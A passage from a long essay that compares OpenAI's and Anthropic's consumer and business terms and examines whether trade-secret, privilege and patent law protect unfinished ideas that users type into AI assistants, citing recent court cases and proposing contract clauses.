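The model does not fully apply to AI providers. Its platform learns about demand only once a product is on sale, whereas an AI provider may see the idea months earlier and could launch first. A data patent that started when the user typed the idea might expire before she had finished the work. Madsen and Vellodi also assume that the platform can make a believable promise about how much it will copy, for example by committing to a public budget for copying. Outsiders could at least check a budget for copying products on sale. But users couldn't see whether an AI provider had kept a promise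 to copy nothing, so a provider that kept it might be trusted no more than one that broke it.

### The case for letting providers enter and learn

A platform's entry often benefits customers. When Amazon started selling a product, shipping cost buyers $1.84 less on average and sales rose. However, Zhu and Liu counted Amazon's shipping as free, which is true only for subscribers and larger orders. Wen and Zhu suggest that the threat of Google's entry may have reduced waste by discouraging developers from building more versions of existing apps. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examined 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that Google's entry increased innovation among photography apps. Leyden attributes that result to the attention Google brought to the whole category.

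Most of these benefits don't depend on private information. Amazon ships cheaply because it ships so much, and Google Photos drew attention because Google launched it. An AI provider could likewise offer a cheaper coding tool without reading anyone's unreleased code. So the case for letting providers enter their customers' markets is much stronger than the case for letting them use what those customers disclose.

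Arrow gives a better argument for providers using what they see. Once an idea exists, passing it on costs very little, so society gains most if everyone can have it for free. On this view, it is an advantage that ideas are hard to own. If a provider learned of the chemist's salt and published it, every battery maker could use it. If a provider published the mathematician's theorem a month before she could, other mathematicians would have it a month earlier.

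Arrow also gave the main objection, that if ideas are free, no one has an incentive to pay for research. The chemist might not have spent four months on salts if she had expected to lose the result. The argument also covers only ideas that the provider shares. If the provider keeps the salt secret and sells the battery, the idea has spread no further than before, and the only change is who profits.

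Learning from users' sessions is fairer to them when the lessons are general. The programmers whose reactions trained Cursor's model also got better suggestions from it. A firm loses nothing if the assistant learns from the firm's sessions to stop misplacing brackets. If the assistant learned from the chemist's sessions, it would improve for her too, but it would also improve for every other battery laboratory, and those laboratories would most value learning what her salt is.

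## What do the providers' contracts promise?

Whether a provider may use the chemist's sessions depends first on which contract she accepted. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individuals and another for businesses, and the business contracts promise far more. Google and Microsoft also treat the two groups differently. Both were among the six companies in the Stanford HAI study that train on consumer chats by default, but Dinneen and Vagle write that every major provider has promised not to train on business customers' data.

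The table compares four contracts. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which has a separate edition for Europe, or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Businesses agree to OpenAI's *Services Agreement* or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The dates for the business contracts come from ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

| | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business |
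| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | October 8, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | June 17, 2025 |
| Training by default | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User's choice | Opt out, for new conversations | Opt out, except for rated or safety-flagged chats | Opt in | Opt in |
| Retention | No period in the terms | No period in the terms | Deletion within 30 days after the contract ends | Destruction on request; at least 30 days by default for Fable models |
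| Human review | No specific clause | Mentions safety review | No specific clause | For Fable models, approved staff may read flagged chats |
| Feedback | Free use by OpenAI | Free use by Anthropic, which stores the whole rated chat | Free use by OpenAI | Free use by Anthropic |
| Changes to terms | 30 days' notice if materially adverse | At Anthropic's discretion | 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the effect material | 30 days' notice, except for legal changes |
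| Audit | None | None | Yearly copy of a security audit report; inspections for personal data only | None in the main terms |
| Cap on liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |

The OpenAI business clauses come from the May 2025 text of the agreement. The current version keeps the 12-month cap and the promise about customer content. OpenAI repeated most of the other clauses in an edition for the US government, approved in April 2026.

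### What an individual agrees to

Until Anthropic changed its consumer terms in October 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if the user sent feedback about them or a safety review flagged them. It now trains on them unless the user opts out, and even then it may train on chats that meet either condition.

OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so the date Andreas Thom changed his settings is important. To keep a single conversation out of training, a user can choose Temporary Chat, but must do so before typing anything sensitive. It is unclear from Anthropic's consumer terms what happens to sessions from before an opt-out.

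Opting out of training may also leave other uses open. Anthropic may use consumer material "to develop other products and services, including training our models", unless the user opts out "of training". The opt-out could end all product development with the user's material, or only training. The contract's next sentence supports the second reading, because it lists exceptions only for "model training".

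OpenAI's wording is clearer, though not more protective. One paragraph lets the company use content to develop and improve its services, and a separate paragraph lets users opt out of training. Even if the chemist has opted out, a product manager could still study her sessions to design an assistant for battery laboratories. OpenAI's permission does not clearly cover selling a battery additive, which is unlikely to count as one of its "Services". Anthropic's phrase "other products and services" has no such limit.

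Neither company gives consumers a confidentiality clause like the one it gives businesses. If the chemist pays $20 a month and proves a breach, the caps would limit her to $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, as far as local law allows caps. A researcher who also teaches may get a better promise, because OpenAI's *Education Terms*, which cover ChatGPT for Teachers, bar the company from using content to develop or improve its services.

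### Training, improving and everything else

OpenAI's main promise in its business contract is not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's is that it "may not train models" on customer content. OpenAI's promise seems broader, since a company can improve a product in many ways without training a model.

Customers can waive the protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the *Services Agreement* replaced in May 2025, had no exception for customers who agree to this. If a business joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program, Anthropic may use its data "in connection with Anthropic's products and services" under the *Service Specific Terms*, which includes training but is not limited to it.

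Dinneen and Vagle argue that both promises leave gaps even when a customer has agreed to nothing. Their first concern is what counts as customer content, which both companies define as inputs plus outputs. Anthropic defines outputs as responses to inputs, so if it summarizes a firm's sessions for its own use and never sends the firm that summary, the summary may not be an output. Usage records, such as when a firm's engineers work and which features they use most, may not be inputs, because nobody submitted them.

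They also worry about what counts as training or improving. A provider could turn a customer's problem into a test question, or use it to adjust a model's standing instructions or to decide which model should answer which request. Suppose the software firm's agent fails on a hard bug in an unreleased product, and the provider adds the bug to the tests it uses to choose its next coding model. The firm's problem has then helped the provider build a better competitor, even though the provider hasn't trained a model on the firm's code.

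OpenAI's definition of "Services" strengthens this concern. It covers services for businesses and developers that customers can buy or use through their accounts. Read literally, a promise not to improve those services doesn't cover an internal model that only OpenAI's mathematicians can use, or a new consumer product.

### How much the confidentiality clauses add

Dinneen and Vagle's reading is too pessimistic in one respect, because they quote only half of OpenAI's clause. The sentence before the part they quote allows OpenAI to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. This is already a list of permitted uses, which is the approach they recommend, and it does not include improving an internal mathematics model.

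They also leave out the confidentiality clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat customer content as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use this information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. OpenAI accepts similar limits. Using a customer's files to plan a rival product would probably break the contract even if no model were trained, because neither company needs to plan one to serve the customer.

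The next table applies the clauses to the software firm. It is a reading of their wording, which an arbitrator might see differently.

| What the provider does | Does the main promise cover it? | Do the confidentiality clauses cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a model on the firm's code | Yes | Yes |
| Turns the firm's bug into a test question | Probably at OpenAI; doubtful at Anthropic | Probably |
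| Lets a product team read the firm's plans | Yes at OpenAI, because of its list; no at Anthropic | Yes |
| Summarises sessions for safety, then reuses the summaries to plan products | Unclear | Probably, if the summaries still contain the idea |
| Counts how many firms ask about the same feature | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notices that the firm's usage has tripled | Probably not | Probably not |

The critique is therefore right about aggregated counts and usage records, but less convincing about material that still contains a customer's idea, such as a summary of a secret method, whatever the provider calls it. However, the provider has to process the conversations to make a count, and a customer could argue that this processing is itself a forbidden use. The provider would have a good answer if it had already made the counts to detect abuse.

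OpenAI separates usage records from content. In an addendum to the US government edition, it defines "System Data" to include usage statistics, analytics and support requests, to the extent that they contain no customer content. Its promise to store the government's content in the United States does not cover this data.

The feedback clauses leave another gap. OpenAI may "use and exploit" feedback about its services without restriction, and Anthropic may use it without obligation. If an engineer complains that the assistant keeps failing at a new kind of database index, and describes the index, the message is both feedback and confidential information, and neither contract clearly settles which clause takes precedence.

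Both companies also exclude anything they develop without using the customer's information. That is fair, since a customer shouldn't be able to block a provider's own work by typing a similar idea into a chatbot. But a dispute will then often depend on what happened inside the provider.

Confidentiality may also end too early. Anthropic's duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 text doesn't list confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination, though it does list the clause that denies OpenAI any intellectual property rights in customer content. The government edition adds confidentiality to the list. OpenAI deletes most content within 30 days of termination, but employees who saw it may still remember it.

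### What happens if a provider breaks the promise

Customers could rarely tell whether a provider had broken its promises, and the contracts give them little help. OpenAI will send a customer its latest security audit report once a year, but the audit may cover only defenses against outside attackers and not how people inside the company use customers' ideas.

OpenAI's data processing addendum, which is part of the business agreement, goes further by letting a customer inspect OpenAI's practices once a year, at the customer's expense, where data protection law requires it. But the addendum covers only personal data, which would include the chemist's name but not her salt. The text attached to the US government edition allows an inspection only if it is necessary to confirm how OpenAI handles such data.

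If a customer did prove a breach, the cap could make the damages trivial. In the previous section's invented example, a provider stood to gain $10 million from using a customer's idea, but would lose $300 million in business and $100 million in damages if caught. At a 3% chance of discovery, the average penalty was $12 million, enough to deter the provider. If the customer pays the provider $2 million a year and the contract caps damages at that amount, the average penalty falls to about $9.1 million, which is less than the provider would gain by using the idea.

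OpenAI lifts its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so an OpenAI team that deliberately took a customer's design would expose the company to full damages. Customers can also claim lost profits when OpenAI breaches confidentiality, though the cap still applies if the breach was merely careless. Anthropic excludes lost profits and keeps its cap for everything except certain claims by third parties. Its contract makes no exception for deliberate theft, but it applies these limits only as far as the law permits, and a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply them in such a case.

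Both business contracts require arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, so small firms that each lost a little could not sue together. Customers of either company can still ask for an order to stop the misuse, which might be worth more than damages if the product has not yet launched.

### Customers may not compete, but providers may

Anthropic's business customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service", including a competing AI model, without its approval. OpenAI's restriction is narrower. It bars customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, but not from building other competing products. The consumer terms differ in the same way. None of the four contracts stops the provider from entering a customer's market.

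Providers have a good reason for part of this asymmetry. A rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and a provider that couldn't forbid this would in effect be selling its research for the price of a subscription. OpenAI's restriction covers little more than this. Anthropic's also applies to a company that never trains a model but builds, say, a coding tool with Claude's help.

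Anthropic's clause also covers more products whenever Anthropic launches one of its own. A start-up that sold contract-review software in January 2026 had little reason to think it competed with Anthropic. After Anthropic released its legal add-ons in February, the same software might count as a competing product. Anthropic has kept supplying many such companies, and its contract expressly lets customers power their own products with its models. But Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the rule, so a customer's access depends partly on how Anthropic interprets "competing".

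A fairer clause could forbid the provider to use a customer's material to compete with that customer, just as OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to build rival models. It would not have to ban the provider from competing altogether.

### Why Fable came with a retention requirement

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, without the option of zero data retention. Businesses that had that option on older models had to let their data be stored for at least 30 days or keep using those models. Some dangerous uses show up only across many requests, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). A filter that checks one request at a time could miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question until one works, or who spreads an espionage campaign over many innocent-looking tasks.

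Under these rules, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open one if, for example, an automatic system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do so. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or must keep it by law. In lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a user quotes a further promise that Anthropic will not use the data to train new Claude models or "for any non-safety-related purpose". This is stronger than the training promise in the main contract because it would also rule out using the data for product planning.

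The requirement also affected people who had no contract with Anthropic. Harvey, the legal AI company, warns its customers in *Extended AI Features* that Anthropic keeps everything Fable 5 processes for 30 days. A client's confidential merger plan could therefore pass from a law firm to Harvey and then to Anthropic.

Dinneen and Vagle treat Fable 5 as evidence that a company with the best model can impose terms that customers would otherwise refuse. But Anthropic eased its data retention rule with Fable 5.1, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that it did so in response to customers' complaints about price, retention and safeguards. Anthropic announced a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that keeps the stored data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

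The 30-day rule is still the default for Fable 5.2, released on November 9, so the headline overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal business applications while the company introduces the new system. The exemption is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. A large bank may therefore be able to use the newest model without Anthropic retaining its data, while a small software firm that doesn't qualify still has to accept 30-day retention or use a different model.

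### Clauses a customer could ask for

Dinneen and Vagle recommend that contracts list what a provider may do, forbid everything else, and cover information the provider infers or synthesises as well as what customers type. The following wording builds on these ideas and replaces "Customer Content" with the broader term "Customer Material".

1. **Permitted uses.** Provider may use Customer Material only to deliver and bill for the service, keep it secure, detect abuse and comply with the law. Provider may not use it for any other purpose.
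2. **Derived data.** Customer Material means inputs, outputs, connected files and usage records. It includes any summary, category, score, statistic or test question that Provider makes from them, even after removing names.
3. **No competing use.** Provider may not use Customer Material to choose, plan or carry out research or product development, for itself or anyone else. Provider remains free to compete without using Customer Material.
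4. **Audit.** Once a year, and whenever Customer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, an independent auditor may inspect Provider's access logs, internal searches and training records. The auditor will tell Customer whether Provider complied, without revealing other customers' data.
5. **Changes and duration.** Provider may change these clauses only with Customer's signature. They continue after the contract ends.
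6. **Liability.** No cap or exclusion of lost profits applies if Provider breaks these clauses.

The US government has already obtained some of these terms. Its version of OpenAI's contract forbids the company to use customer content to train models, except for the customer's own benefit, or to use it "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement. The ban on commercial use covers much of the third clause. Both sides must also sign any material change to the contract, and confidentiality continues after it ends. The government did not get a general right to audit how OpenAI uses the government's ideas.

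Providers would probably resist the second clause most. Read strictly, it would stop them from counting how many customers use a feature, and they need these counts to plan capacity and fix faults. A reasonable compromise would allow counts across many customers that show the load on the system but not what the customers are working on.

A business customer of OpenAI should try to put such clauses in a signed order form. OpenAI's agreement ranks the order form above its other documents, and most later updates do not apply to order forms already signed by both sides. Clauses in the main agreement are less secure, because OpenAI's *Service Terms*, last updated in November 2026, override that agreement where the two conflict.

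A founder on a free plan has no order form and can't negotiate. Smaller businesses also have little bargaining power, and often don't know what terms others have obtained. Dinneen and Vagle propose a legal safe harbour that would let companies share their negotiated data terms without risking an antitrust case. They note that AI companies have offered customers better protection once other customers' terms became known. The government edition of OpenAI's terms is already public, so any business can ask for the same wording.

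## Does the law protect an unfinished idea typed into an AI assistant?

Users without a negotiated contract can still rely on the general law. Trade-secret law suits unfinished ideas best, because it protects ideas and facts as well as wording and requires no registration. But it helps business customers far more than individuals, because the owner of a secret must normally have shared it only with people who had a duty to protect it.

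In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law. The European Union adopted a trade-secrets directive in the same year. Judges on both sides of the Atlantic work through much the same steps:

1. The information must be secret, meaning that people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out, and it must be valuable because it is secret.
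2. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.
3. The defendant must have misappropriated it, either by acquiring it through improper means such as theft, or by using or disclosing it in breach of a duty.
4. The defendant is not liable if it reached the same result by independent derivation, or by reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works.
5. If the owner wins, the court can forbid further use and award damages.

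Users send their material to an AI provider willingly, so the provider rarely breaks the law by acquiring it. A user has to show that the provider later used or disclosed the secret, and that it had a duty not to.

### Which ideas qualify as trade secrets?

The software firm starts in the best position, because courts routinely treat unreleased source code as a trade secret. Once the product is on sale, the firm can still keep its code secret, but rivals may study the product's visible features and write their own version.

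The founder's general concept is probably too common to be a trade secret, but the names of customers who agreed to pay and the prices they accepted could qualify. Even a bare idea can be a trade secret, as the small company Altavion showed in a case against a Konica Minolta research subsidiary. In talks with the subsidiary, Altavion had described a way to print a barcode on a paper document that can be used to verify the document's authenticity. The talks failed, and the subsidiary filed patent applications on the technology. In 2014 a California appeals court upheld an award of $1 million, plus interest and legal fees. But Altavion had a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a founder using a free chatbot does not have one.

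It is less clear whether the law protects the mathematician's idea. The US Act covers information only if it has "independent economic value" and relates to a product or service that somebody sells or intends to sell across state or national borders. A theorem about fluids may meet neither condition. In 1986 a federal appeals court refused to treat Church of Scientology scriptures as trade secrets under California law when the claimed benefit was spiritual, because the law required a commercial advantage. A judge might also decide that academic credit is not a commercial advantage.

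Her best answer is that the Act also counts value to other people who could profit from the secret. OpenAI spent computing worth an estimated $15 million on famous problems in one week, so a hint about one of them is worth money to an AI company. The value of a theorem that speeds up an algorithm or breaks a code would be even easier to show. She would also have a better chance in Europe. The directive's preamble counts information as commercially valuable if its misuse would undermine the holder's "scientific and technical potential". English judges can enforce a duty of confidence even when a secret has no commercial value, as long as the recipient should have realised it was confidential.

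### Does telling the provider destroy the secret?

Sharing a trade secret doesn't end its legal protection if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that owners lose their property right when they disclose a secret to people with no such duty. Monsanto had given a government agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it assessed competitors' products. Between 1972 and 1978, a statute had promised to protect such data, so Monsanto could seek compensation for what it had submitted in those years. Its rights depended on the promise in force when it submitted the data. AI users would therefore benefit from keeping a dated copy of the terms they worked under.

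A confidentiality agreement can also fail to protect a secret if its owner skips a required formality. Convolve, a small technology company, showed Compaq and Seagate a method for making disk drives faster and quieter. Their agreement protected what Convolve said in meetings only if Convolve confirmed in writing afterwards that it was confidential. Convolve didn't, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost legal protection for those secrets. Business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid this problem because their contracts already treat customer content as confidential.

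The Northern District of California applied these principles in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, claimed that OpenAI had watched her ChatGPT sessions and turned her methods into features such as persistent memory and ChatGPT Agent. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed her claims in January 2026 and did not let her try again. He reasoned that by developing her "protocols and frameworks" in ChatGPT, she had shared them with a company that had no obligation to keep them secret. She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the outputs and that she'd had no real choice about accepting those terms. Tigar considered both points irrelevant because the test was whether she had kept the information secret. Her appeal was pending in May 2026, according to *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026).

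*Trinidad* is a poor test of a serious claim. Judge Tigar called the plaintiff's story "highly improbable", and courts had dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. He didn't discuss opt-outs from training, and other judges don't have to follow him. But his main reason would apply equally to a careful mathematician with a consumer account.

Taken strictly, that reason goes too far, because if typing an idea into ChatGPT means it is no longer secret, a hacker who stole the mathematician's chats could argue that they contained no secrets. A judge could avoid this by holding that her idea is still a secret, since hardly anyone knows it, but that the consumer terms allow OpenAI to use it. She would then have a claim against the hacker but would still lose a case against OpenAI.

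Commercial law firms already advise clients to assume that ideas typed into consumer AI accounts lose legal protection. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe With AI?* (2026) interprets the early decisions as depending on the provider's terms and settings, so the same file may keep its protection under a business contract but lose it in an unrestricted public tool.

The law may treat an employee's mistake differently. In 2023, Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT to check it for errors, an incident that Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) cites as a warning. If the software firm had forbidden this, it could argue that it took reasonable steps to keep the code secret and that its employee, not the firm, disclosed it. The US Act also covers people who learn, before acting on a secret, that they received it by accident. So the firm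 should tell the provider at once, before anyone uses the code.

### Can chatbot users expect confidentiality?

Judges have said more about chatbots and confidentiality in other kinds of cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman under investigation for fraud had worked out his defence in conversations with Claude. Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that prosecutors could read the 31 documents recording those conversations. Legal privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer, but Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' chats, train on them and disclose them to others.

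Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* points out that Rakoff did not consider whether opting out of training would have made a difference. Opting out might not have helped much. He relied on a policy from February 2025, before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default. An opt-out also would not affect his other ground, the company's right to pass chats to third parties.

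A critique in Lawfare argues that Rakoff gave the policy's wording too much weight. Lawyers can store privileged files with a cloud company without losing the privilege if the company takes reasonable care of them. That comparison is fair, but a storage company doesn't normally reserve the right to build products from its customers' files.

A Michigan court was more generous in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, holding that a woman representing herself had not given up protection for her case preparation by using ChatGPT. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* quotes the court's view that such programs "are tools, not persons", even with administrators in the background. This reasoning worked because her opponent in court was someone other than those administrators. It would help the mathematician less, because she suspects the administrators themselves.

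The most practical standard comes from *Morgan v. V2X*, where the court had to decide when the parties could put confidential documents into an AI tool. According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, the provider's contract must forbid training on the material and disclosing it to outsiders, and must let users delete it on request. A software firm that chose its AI provider by these criteria could plausibly say it had taken reasonable steps to keep its ideas secret, although the ruling concerned documents in a lawsuit, not trade secrets.

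### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

Users' chats have also become evidence in a lawsuit the users aren't part of. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and want to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). For months, the order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete users' chats, though OpenAI later regained the ability to delete them.

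Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but she refused, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein contrasted chatbot users with people secretly recorded on phone calls. He described chats as something users "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI", according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*.

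The order exposes few trade secrets directly. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that the sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants could read it, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. A lemma from 2023 might be in the sample, but competing mathematicians would not see it.

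Stein's wording may do more harm than the order itself. A provider could quote it against a user who claims a trade secret, and Rakoff has already cited the decision in *Heppner*. But Stein was deciding whether lawyers could examine the chats under court-imposed secrecy, which would hardly have been needed if users had made their chats public by typing them.

Courts will also order the disclosure of one person's chat history when it is relevant to a case. In December 2026, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the ChatGPT records of the person responsible for a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026).

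### Who would probably win?

The table covers only cases in which the provider used the idea and the user can prove it. The results are predictions under US law, and no court has yet decided most of these situations.

| User | Consumer account | Business account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematician | She probably loses. The provider has no duty of confidence, and her theorem may lack economic value. | Her trade-secret claim is doubtful for lack of economic value. A claim for breach of contract is stronger, but she may have little financial loss to show. |
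| Software firm | It probably loses on code it chose to send. It has a better case if an employee broke its rules and it warned the provider quickly. | It probably wins. |
| Founder | The founder probably loses, even on customers and prices. | The founder could win on customers and prices, but probably not on the general concept. |

No user appears to have won a claim over an unfinished idea typed into an AI assistant. The closest business case is against Figma, a design software company. Raza Khan, a start-up founder, accused it of training AI models on customers' designs after promising not to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figma Trained AI on User Data Without Consent, Class Action Says* (2025). His claims include misappropriation of trade secrets, according to Terms.Law's *Figma and Salesforce Sued Over AI Training Data* (2025). In May 2026 a judge sent Khan to arbitration because he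 had accepted terms that required it, as Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports. The judge did not decide whether Figma had misused anything. OpenAI and Anthropic also require business customers to arbitrate, so the strongest claims may produce few public rulings.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over outside contractors who read users' conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, not that anyone took their ideas.

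### How could a user prove it?

People who misuse a secret seldom leave written proof, so courts let owners rely on circumstantial evidence. If the defendant had access to the secret and then produced something very similar, a judge or jury may infer that the defendant used it. The defendant can respond with evidence that it developed its version independently.

A user can easily show that the company had access to their chats, since it stores them, but will find it much harder to show that the team that made the product did. Similarity is weak evidence of copying when both sides worked from the same published papers, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. A provider whose AI agents made the discovery may have a complete record of their work. That record would be excellent evidence that the agents didn't look anything up in a user's account, but it wouldn't show what the model had already learned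 from training.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how demanding judges can be even when the plaintiff is a large company. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to obtain source code and other secrets. In California, having someone else's secret is not enough without evidence of use, and courts won't simply assume use, as Tishler (2026), in *xAI v. OpenAI*, explains. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her view that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. xAI has appealed. It could at least name the engineers, whereas a user usually has no idea who, if anyone, read a chat.

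An owner must also say exactly what the secret is. This year the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim from a software company that had described what its program did but not how it worked. According to JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, the trial judge had compared this to accusing someone of stealing an apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. The chemist could name her salt and its dose, but the software firm would find it harder to identify its secret if the provider had learned from thousands of sessions how the firm generally approaches problems. Dinneen and Vagle think this accumulated know-how is often the most valuable thing a provider could take. They add that a collection of public facts can be a trade secret, but only if its value comes from secrecy.

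In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit made federal trade secret claims harder to win on the West Coast, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It ruled in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) that the owner of a secret must prove that others could not readily have found it out by proper means. The jury instructions had put that burden on the defendant, so the court ordered a new trial. Comet lost its $40 million verdict, although it had accused three engineers of taking thousands of documents.

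AI makes that burden harder to meet. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) warns that AI tools may make former secrets "readily ascertainable". If a provider shows that a model trained without the mathematician's chats can find her lemma for $50 of computing, she would struggle to argue that the lemma was hard to discover. She has a much better argument if the model needs millions of dollars and 10,000 agents. The cost of rediscovery will keep falling, so courts should consider the cost at the time the provider used the idea, not at the time of trial.

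A user in California may do best to sue under both federal and state law. State law requires owners to identify their secrets before they can examine the defendant's records on them. Federal law is more flexible, and the Ninth Circuit has said that judges should rarely dismiss a federal claim for vagueness at that early stage, according to Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026). But state law is better for the user when the dispute is over whether the secret was easy to find out, because the defendant has to prove that it was, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets Were Not*.

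Once a court lets a user examine the provider's records, it could order a search of the training data. OpenAI told the court in the publishers' case that it couldn't search its training data, but the publishers now say this was false. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував доказы в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, they cite an OpenAI engineer's testimony that the company had already run such searches and built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the publishers sued. They asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. If they are right, a provider could also search for the mathematician's lemma, and would find it harder to claim that the search was impossible.

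### What can a court do once a model has learned the idea?

A US court can order the defendant to stop using a trade secret. It can also make the defendant pay for the owner's losses and hand over its own profits, or pay a reasonable royalty instead. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award extra damages of up to twice that amount. European courts have similar powers and can order the recall or destruction of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret.

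These remedies work well against a product. If the provider sells a battery containing the chemist's salt, the court can stop the sales. It can also cancel a head start. In the earlier example of ten possible lines of attack, a judge might keep the provider off the market for four and a half months, the average time the hint saved.

A model is harder to deal with, because nobody can point to the part that holds one user's idea. The court could order the provider to delete the whole model. US regulators have obtained such orders. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures. But that was a settlement over small models to which the users' photos were central, whereas one secret is a tiny part of the trillions of words used to train a general-purpose model. Deleting such a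 model would also hurt millions of customers. Dinneen and Vagle therefore consider deletion unlikely and suggest a royalty instead.

A judge could order something narrower, such as retraining without the user's data at the next scheduled update, or a filter that stops the model from suggesting the salt. But the provider would have to store the secret in order to filter it. None of this helps the mathematician much. Once the provider has published her theorem, no order can undo that, and a royalty on a proof that earns nothing may be close to zero.

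### Patents go to the first inventor to file

Unlike trade-secret law, a patent would protect the chemist even against someone who arrived at her invention independently. She generally has to file before the invention becomes public, though in the US she has a year to file after disclosing it herself. Europe has no comparable general grace period.

Golan and colleagues argue that typing an invention into a consumer chatbot may already make it public, because the provider has no duty to keep it secret and training could put it within reach of other users. They cite *Egbert v. Lippmann* (1881), in which an inventor gave a friend a pair of corset springs. She wore them where nobody could see them, but the Supreme Court called this public use because he had put no restriction on her. They also note that the US Patent Office has an AI tool that can find earlier publications relevant to an application.

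The argument from training is weak. The Patent Office's tool doesn't search strangers' chats, models rarely reproduce a text they saw once, and other chemists could not, with reasonable effort, find a conversation on a company's server. The argument from the lack of a duty of confidence is stronger, especially in Europe, where information can count as public once a single person who is free to pass it on has access to it. No court has settled the question. If a US court treated the prompt as the disclosure, the chemist's one-year grace period would have started with the first message that described the invention. She has been using the assistant for four months, so she might have only eight months left.

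The greater danger is that the provider files first. Since 2013 the US, like Europe, has given the patent to the first inventor to file, not the first to have the idea. If the provider's team independently found the same salt and filed a day before her, it would normally get the patent, even if she could prove from her chat history that she had known about the salt since spring. Patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so she might not learn about the provider's filing until then.

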